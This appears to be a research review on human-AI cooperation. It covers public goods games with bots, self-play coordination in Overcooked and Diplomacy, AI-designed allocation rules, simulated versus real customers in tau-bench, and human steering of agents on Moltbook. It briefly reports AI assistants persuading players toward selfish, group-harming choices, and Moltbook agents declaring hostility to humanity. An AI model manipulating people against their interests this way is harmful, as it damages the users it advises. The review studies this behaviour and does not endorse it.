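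The label also had no detectable effect on how participants played a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards. About 19% of participants doubted what they had been told about their group, but excluding them did not change the main result.

The bot's strategy made little difference either. A bot that contributed everything added 37.5 tokens to each player's earnings every round, and one that contributed nothing added none, but people contributed similar amounts alongside both. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much each member had contributed. If they barely reacted to the bot's contributions, it is less surprising that they did not react to its label.

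The experiment therefore does not show what people would do if they could see each player's contribution, or how they would treat an agent that adapts to them. Unlike a scripted bot, an LLM agent could promise to contribute next round, complain about a free-rider or learn that the others will tolerate selfishness.

### When people can single out the AI

Other evidence suggests that people treat AI partners worse when they know which partners are AI, as in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* cites Karpus and colleagues (2021), who reported that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI, and Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. In the latter study, letting players punish one another narrowed the gap in cooperation, but only punishments and rewards together closed it.

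The evidence is mixed. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found no significant difference between how much people cooperated with human partners and with AI partners in a prisoner's dilemma.

The label may have had no effect in the public goods experiment because players were anonymous, and people cannot exploit or punish a player whose actions they cannot see. The share of agents could also explain the result, since people were a majority in those groups, whereas Makovi and colleagues' participants thought they were surrounded by machines. An experiment would need to vary visibility and agent share separately to find out which matters. If visibility is the main cause, a platform could weaken cooperation by showing who contributed what, without changing its agents.

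### Bots that change how people cooperate

Fardnia and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Christakis, Hirokazu Shirado and others in which adding even simple bots to a human network also improved coordination and cooperation when researchers placed the bots strategically. The benefit depended on how the bots behaved, where they sat in the network and how well connected they were.

It can be hard to tell how much of an improvement in cooperation comes from an intelligent agent's choices. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tested ways of recommending new connections to people playing a cooperation game. About 70% of group members cooperated at the start. By round 15, cooperation had fallen to 43% on fixed networks but only to 57% with random recommendations. Researchers who add an intelligent agent that rearranges a network should therefore compare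 it with random rearrangement as well as with a fixed network.

Agents can also influence cooperation by advising players rather than playing. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for collective-risk games, mostly in groups of five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens, and the group needed an average contribution of 6 to avoid an 80% chance of losing the tokens they kept. Some players chatted with an AI assistant before finalising their contribution.

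Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions and helped groups meet the target, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that encouraged selfishness had a larger and longer-lasting effect in the opposite direction, especially when they tailored their arguments to the player. Their advice was bad even for a group of purely selfish players. If everyone contributed 6 tokens, each kept 4 for certain, but if everyone contributed nothing, each kept only 2 on average.

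## Agents trained without people and then paired with them

Cooperation can fail in a social dilemma because players gain by holding back. It can also fail between players who want exactly the same thing, if they have learned different ways of getting it. This is a particular risk with self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favoring those that earn more reward. The algorithm that people undercut in the pricing experiments had also learned against other programs.

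### Two equally good conventions

Two players walking towards each other in a corridor pass smoothly only if both keep left or both keep right.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 each | 0 each |
| Agent keeps right | 0 each | 1 each |

If an agent and its copies happen to keep left slightly more often early in training, keeping left scores slightly higher, and soon they always do it. Another training run could just as easily end with all of them keeping right. Both agents score a perfect 1 with their own copies, so their self-play scores don't show which will do better with people. If people keep right 90% of the time, the agent that keeps right will average 0.9 with them, and the one that keeps left will average 0.1.

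Self-play is much safer in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss than in a cooperative game. If the competitive game is balanced, an agent that reaches the equilibrium won't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points against a strong opponent, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it expects 8 points with a strong partner, and a human mistake leaves it with 1.

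### Cooking with a person

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for a shared reward. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained one program on each half to imitate the players. One program served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in tests.

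The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did far better.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model outscored both the agent trained by self-play and the one trained within a population of agents. In the other two, it roughly tied with the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation.

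Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The proxy, a fixed model of human behaviour, could not adapt in this way. Such a model can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will do with real people. It may also miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitation models in Overcooked did not cover the full range of human play.

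Training with an imitation model may also have helped because the model behaves more erratically than a trained agent, which might prepare its partner for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. They seem to have been right about self-play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jha and others in which self-play across many kitchens produced agents that worked well with people.

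### Diplomacy among copies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk. They write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack, so two allies who would both benefit from an attack can fail because they chose different targets.

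Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the agent DORA by self-play, without any human games, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In a two-player version of the game, which is purely competitive, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the full game, they put one agent among six copies of another. A player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so equally good players average 14.3%.

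| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which was trained to imitate more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from human games, but it looks one turn ahead. DORA could outplay the older DipNet, but it scored slightly less than an equal share when it played against six SearchBots. When one SearchBot played against six DORAs, it could do almost nothing.

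The last two rows are the best evidence that self-play had found arbitrary conventions. Both agents used the same method and neither had learned from people, yet each did badly among copies of the other, which human error can't explain.

### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to penalise an agent during training for moving away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use a penalty from earlier work by Jacob and others. Each player *i* maximises

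ũ_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ·D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

- π_i is the player's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible action, and π_−i stands for the other players' policies.
- u_i is the player's expected reward under those policies.
- τ_i is the anchor policy, which gives each action the probability estimated by a model that imitates human games.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_i(a)·log[π_i(a)/τ_i(a)] over all actions *a*. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose.
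- λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of the penalty.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ_i(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B has a slightly higher expected reward (0.6 versus 0.5).

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
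|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

A heavy penalty makes the agent imitate people, while a light one lets it deviate for small gains in reward. If A and B were worth the same, the agent would keep the human 90–10 split at any λ above zero. The penalty therefore has the most influence when the options have similar rewards, which is also when self-play without the penalty can settle on an arbitrary convention.

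Starting from human play is not enough by itself. In the 2022 study, an agent that began by imitating people and then improved through self-play without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

The team's new agent, Diplodocus, used a range of λ values. When planning, it treated the other players as a mixture of types, some that kept very close to human habits and others that were freer to pursue reward. It then chose its own moves with a low λ.

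### A tournament with people

Diplodocus came in two versions, Low and High, which differed in the penalties used during training. Both played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation model. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The team also measured each agent's score in games among AI agents.

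| Agent | Average score among AI agents | Average score among people (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% (± 4) |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% (± 4) |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% (± 4) |
| DORA | 13% | 13% (± 3) |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The difference between them is much larger than the margin of error, but the difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is not, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. The tournament therefore supports using human data more strongly than it supports Diplodocus's particular way of using it.

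DORA's failure was also milder than the games against copies might suggest. DORA scored 13%, and because the scores in each game add up to 100%, the six people playing with it averaged (100 − 13)/6 = 14.5%. DORA had never seen a human game, yet it played about as well as an ordinary participant. But the same method had produced an agent that beat top players when cooperation wasn't needed.

The AI-only scores predicted the results with people quite well here, probably because most of the AI agents had learned from human games. Scores from a population containing only copies of DORA would have predicted those results much less well.

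### A redistribution rule that people voted for

In Overcooked and Diplomacy, the trained agent was another player. Two other projects trained an AI to set the rules for a group of people. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a public goods game in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. The players' contributions to a common fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how the fund was divided.

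The researchers recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions. These virtual players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they received. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most virtual votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

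| Rival rule | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% of 776 |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% of 740 |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| A rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% of 736 |

As the simulation predicted, the third rival was the hardest of the standard rules to beat. The trained rule won overall, but when coins were most unequal it received 47.4% of the vote and had no reliable advantage over that rival.

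The comparison in the last row tests whether human data helped. Koster and colleagues trained both rules in the same way, except that the simulated players imitated people for one rule and maximised their own earnings for the other. When players started with unequal coins, the rule built for self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Support for the rule based on human data was about 60% in these groups. When players started with equal coins, the two rules performed almost identically and the vote was close to even. So human data improved the rule only where people behaved differently from the self-interested players.

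### A manager for a shared resource

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a resource that people could exhaust. In the game, a manager hands out units from a shared pool to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty. The researchers trained an AI manager on virtual players to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game.

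Another 640 people then played in 160 groups of four, a quarter of which had the AI manager and the rest one of three hand-designed rules. Players with the AI manager kept about 150% more in total than those under the best of these rules, which allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means complete equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. About 60% of games under the proportional rule lasted all 40 rounds, but none ended with all four players still receiving units. With the AI manager, 65% of games lasted all 40 rounds, and at least a third of all games ended with all four players still receiving units.

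Simulations with the virtual players had closely predicted these results, including total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. They also predicted that games with the AI manager would last 271 rounds on average without a limit, but the experiment ended after 40 rounds, so this forecast is untested.

A second experiment tested the virtual players on a rule that was not in their training data. The researchers had noticed that the AI manager shared more equally when the pool was full, and withheld units from people who returned little when it was low, usually for only a few rounds. They wrote a simple formula with similar behaviour:

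allocation to player i = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·s_i, with w = (R/200)²²

Here R is the size of the pool and s_i is the player's share of everything returned in the last round. The formula divides about 10% of the pool equally when it holds 180 units and 57% when it holds 195. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the AI manager, and the two produced similar total earnings among people.

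The Llama agents in the prisoner's dilemma looked realistic on average, but they reacted unrealistically to other players. The virtual players probably did better because their training data came from people playing under many different rules, and so showed how people respond when the rule changes.

People also preferred the simple formula to an improved AI manager that earned them more. They found the formula fairer and easier to understand, which may be partly because the instructions explained it but gave only the AI manager's general aim. The simulation was built to predict contributions and earnings, and the researchers could not tell from a good forecast of those which manager people would like.

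Human data made the simulations more useful in all these games. But the games had fixed rules and measurable payoffs, and people had already played the same game or a close variant many times. Koster and colleagues caution that their players all came from the UK and USA, and that similar principles might not work in more natural settings. An open-ended workplace would be harder to simulate because people can invent new actions and may disagree about what counts as success.

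### Whether scores with AI partners predict scores with people

Researchers often estimate how an agent will do with new partners through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. An agent that has learned an arbitrary convention will usually fail this test. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that, for one popular training method, ordinary cross-play was a reasonable guide to how agents would do with partners other teams had built independently, though these partners were all AI agents too.

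Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on many Overcooked kitchens with many AI partners, and had it predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner's moves. It ranked first in cross-play, with a human proxy, and with 73 people who each played with six agents. The people played in kitchens that the agent had not seen in training, and they rated it the most adaptable. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also tested agents with AI partners, a human model, and real people. Its new method outperformed an earlier one by 22% to 47% when paired with people.

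These results suggest that tests with varied AI partners can help identify a good agent, but they don't establish how well such tests rank the rest. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) have designed a study to check this by comparing a cross-play ranking with a human one. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls its side thrusters. The simulated partners have human-like reaction delays and limited perception, which could make them more realistic without requiring recordings of people.

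*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers proxies for human players for testing agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with limited hints, but reports that the proxies still need validation in games with people.

LLM agents usually have not trained on a task by self-play, but copies of one model can still coordinate because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that could not communicate but knew they were playing the same model. They coordinated better than the standard game-theoretic baseline in most types of two-player game, but were much less reliable in teams. They may lose that advantage with a different partner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) tested pairs of agents on a simulated task. Pairs of reinforcement-learning agents succeeded in all ten attempts and pairs of LLM agents in six,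 but pairs with one of each never succeeded.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested five LLMs against recorded human behaviour in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle must avoid colliding. The LLMs did not coordinate effectively, even when told to reason about the other player or prioritise safety. But the recordings could not slow down or give way as a live person might. The picture-description game is a better test because its players were live, and AIs still did much worse with people than with each other.

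## Simulated customers compared with real ones

In Overcooked, a fixed model of human play made trained agents look worse than they were with live people. Tests of customer-service agents more often make the agents look better than they are. Developers usually have an LLM play the customer in these tests, which makes each test an agent-only society of two, with one agent standing in for a person.

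### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task has three parts:

- The agent has tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings, and company rules that it must follow.
- The simulated customer has private instructions. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clickier one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.
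- An automatic check passes the agent if the final database matches the one expected result and the agent's messages contained any information the customer had to receive.

The agent cannot see the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants, which is harder with some customers than others.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The participants covered all 165 tasks three times, and the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. When 31 LLMs played the customer instead, the agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

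The team also built the User-Sim Index (USI), which scores a simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100. It averages six parts:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

- D1 to D4 cover communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for or express uncertainty about things, and how they react to errors. Each averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.
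- ECE, the calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, after sorting tasks into five levels of difficulty. The gaps count as positive in either direction.
- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

One group of people compared with the others scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. But a high score does not mean that a simulator predicts the agent's success well:

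| Customer | USI | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 simulators overall, yet it predicted success rates as well as another group of people did. For a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed, the calibration error is a better guide than the index.

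### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Simulated customers tend to volunteer the information the agent needs. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode at a time and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

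Simulated customers are also forgiving. When the agent opened a booking that did not match the customer's trip, a person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add bags to that booking anyway. Zhou and colleagues picked these conversations as illustrations, but simulators also used less accusatory language than people in the broader counts.

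The patience of simulated customers matters most when a real customer might leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A sales agent tested on these simulators would get too little practice with people who decide not to buy.

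A simulator can also object often enough but at the wrong moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had LLMs write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the chatbot challenged their view and 8.2% after it agreed with them. One GPT simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly disputed statements that another model judged incorrect, sometimes including the view it was supposed to hold. Such a simulator is a poor test of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give way to users to please them, because it rarely pushes back when the chatbot is right. A second GPT model and two Claude models reacted more like real users, so the problem depends on the simulator.

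### Ratings from people and from models

Zhou and colleagues asked their participants to rate the agent and had LLMs rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed, by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall scores were 18% higher. It gave slightly lower scores than people did for whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Either verdict can be wrong. The check accepts only one final state of the database, even if another would have satisfied the customer, and a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

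In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave an LLM each person's profile and the same tasks. The simulated shoppers reported less satisfaction than the people did. They usually matched the people on whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the simulated customer. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between tests could mistake that difference of 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

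The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks. To choose them, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks from each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. For the other countries, it also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

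Task selection probably explains some of this. An agent that succeeds at a task 15% of the time will fail five runs in a row 44% of the time. Tasks chosen for having no successes will include some that the agent failed by chance, so the group will look easier when rerun. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look harder. Selection does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode", which seems to conflict with the underestimates on hard tasks. The mix of tasks may explain much of the difference. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent in *Lost in Simulation* averaged 67.8% on all the shop tasks but, by design, 50% on the 18 selected ones. The full benchmark therefore has a larger share of easy tasks, where simulators overestimate success, and a smaller share of the hardest. Even on the balanced set of 18, the agent's 50% with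 simulated customers was higher than its 45.2% with Americans.

The studies also used different agents and treated participants differently. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that an LLM judge considered properly role-played, which may have raised the human success rate, since people's mistakes cause many of the failures in these tasks. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. Developers who rely on simulated failures may therefore spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping people explain what they want.

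### Some groups of speakers

The simulator in *Lost in Simulation* represented some people better than others. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
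| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. The gap in success between the two groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that group had only 22 AAVE speakers. Because race and dialect were correlated in the sample, the study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap.

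The differences between countries are less certain. The success rates did not differ significantly, and the calibration errors are noisy. With about 40 people doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance.

Giving the simulator details about where its customer came from did not reliably reduce calibration error. Adding a typical local name and a home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

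### Stronger and specially trained simulators

More capable models are not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Instructions to behave more like a person can also lower the score. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated by errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

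Four models trained to imitate users or humanlike behaviour did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but this was probably because they had trouble following the customer's instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Training simulators on human data has worked better in ordinary chat. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time when the simulator was an ordinary role-playing LLM, which is no better than chance, and 58% of the time when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. On an automated benchmark, enlarging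 the simulator helped only if it had learned from real messages.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduced a simulator trained directly to stay on task and sound natural, but real conversations still scored far higher on both qualities.

A better score may not mean a better simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, to test whether existing measures would detect them. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. The tasks in the study also involved making things such as web apps, which the index was not built for.

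### A medical safety test repeated with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients and asked what care each patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be causing the symptoms. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would. The researchers later repeated the test with LLMs playing the patients.

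| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than those without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Many left out important symptoms at first. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds or more of conversations, but people often did not include it in their answers.

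Besides scoring too high, the simulated patients gave little indication of which cases people would find difficult. For naming conditions, their scores on a case were unrelated to people's scores, and for choosing care they were only weakly related. The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The researchers could not have learned from the simulation that these chatbots didn't help people, though the chatbots are now old and newer ones may help more.

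### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A simulated customer can show that a failure is possible. If an agent cancels the wrong order after a series of ordinary messages, a real customer could send the same messages, so the developer has a fault to fix. Someone still needs to read the conversation, because the simulated customer may have caused the failure by misstating its goal.

Simulated customers also make it cheap to repeat a test after every change to an agent. They may be useful for comparing agents too, but neither τ-bench study shows this, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

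Simulated customers cannot by themselves show how often an agent will fail with the public. That rate depends on how common each kind of customer is:

failure rate = Σ (share of customers who behave in way *k*) × (failure rate with those customers)

Suppose an agent fails with 5% of customers who give full details and 30% of those who give only fragments. If 90% of simulated customers give full details, the failure rate in testing will be 7.5%. If only 40% of real customers do, the true rate will be 20%, even though the simulation gave the correct failure rate for each kind of customer.

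Researchers can use some human data to correct an estimate based on simulated customers, but the people in these studies were paid to play a role. Customers with their own money or health at stake may behave differently from them. If simulated customers never try to leave, reweighting them won't show how an agent treats a customer who does.

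## Public agent networks with people behind the agents

On a public agent network, people may be posing as agents. The best-known case is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Agents there seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Whether any of this is evidence of how agents behave depends on how much of it people produced.

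### How an agent posts

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an LLM agent running on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions and confirms ownership by email and by posting on X. The software then wakes the agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. Each time, the agent reads the feed, decides whether to post or comment, and goes idle.

Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and they can also tell the agent to post at any time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas, though some owners probably give them much more freedom than others. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat schedule may still be carrying out a campaign its owner planned.

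A security failure showed that little kept people off Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media reported that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

Most registered agents, however, never posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 that had done so by October. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly one X account per agent among the profiles that listed an owner. Those accounts may not all belong to different people, because one person can open several, and 71% of them had a default picture and no biography.

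### Inferring human influence from timing

Li tried to tell which agents people were steering from the times of their posts. An agent that follows a four-hour heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in at will should make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

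Two invented agents, which both average four hours between posts, show how it works:

| Agent | Gaps between posts (hours) | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 16 | 6.02 | 1.51 |

Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. In the site's first two weeks, 9,838 agents posted at least five times, the minimum needed for a score. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 29.9% as ambiguous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of agents in the data posted too rarely to classify.

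### Other causes of irregular timing

An agent can look irregular without any intervention from its owner. Suppose it checks in exactly every four hours and posts at each check with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. Its coefficient of variation will be √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks will score about 0.71, which is ambiguous, and one that posts at a tenth of them will score 0.95. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks.

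A shutdown of the site could push an agent's score past 1. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. An agent with 60 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score 1.6, or 1.1 if the long gap were 44 hours. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

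Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook changed its recommended heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, midway through Li's data. An agent that followed both instructions would look less regular than one that ignored the change. When Li scored only the posts from 7 to 10 February, after the shutdown and the heartbeat change, 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous. New agents may explain part of that increase, but one would also expect an increase if those two events had distorted the two-week scores.

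An account can be very irregular and still be plainly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data, counting both posts and comments. They classed 99 as irregular, yet the typical gap between an agent's actions was under four minutes, and many actions came less than a second apart.

Li's method could also misclassify human-directed agents as autonomous. This would happen if an owner scheduled prompts every four hours, or wrote a sales pitch into the agent's files and then left the agent alone.

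### Checking the timing method

Li had no set of agents whose owners were known to have intervened or stayed away, so Li checked the method indirectly. Promotional language, signs of a completed task and exaggerated talk about being an AI had no significant association with the timing classes (Cramér's V was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Characteristics of the owners' X accounts did not support the method either.

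Li argues that the measures pick up different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but the same result would appear if timing did not measure human influence at all. Another comparison showed some sign of a link between timing and naturalness. Clusters of similar posts that came mostly from irregular agents scored 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for clusters that leaned autonomous.

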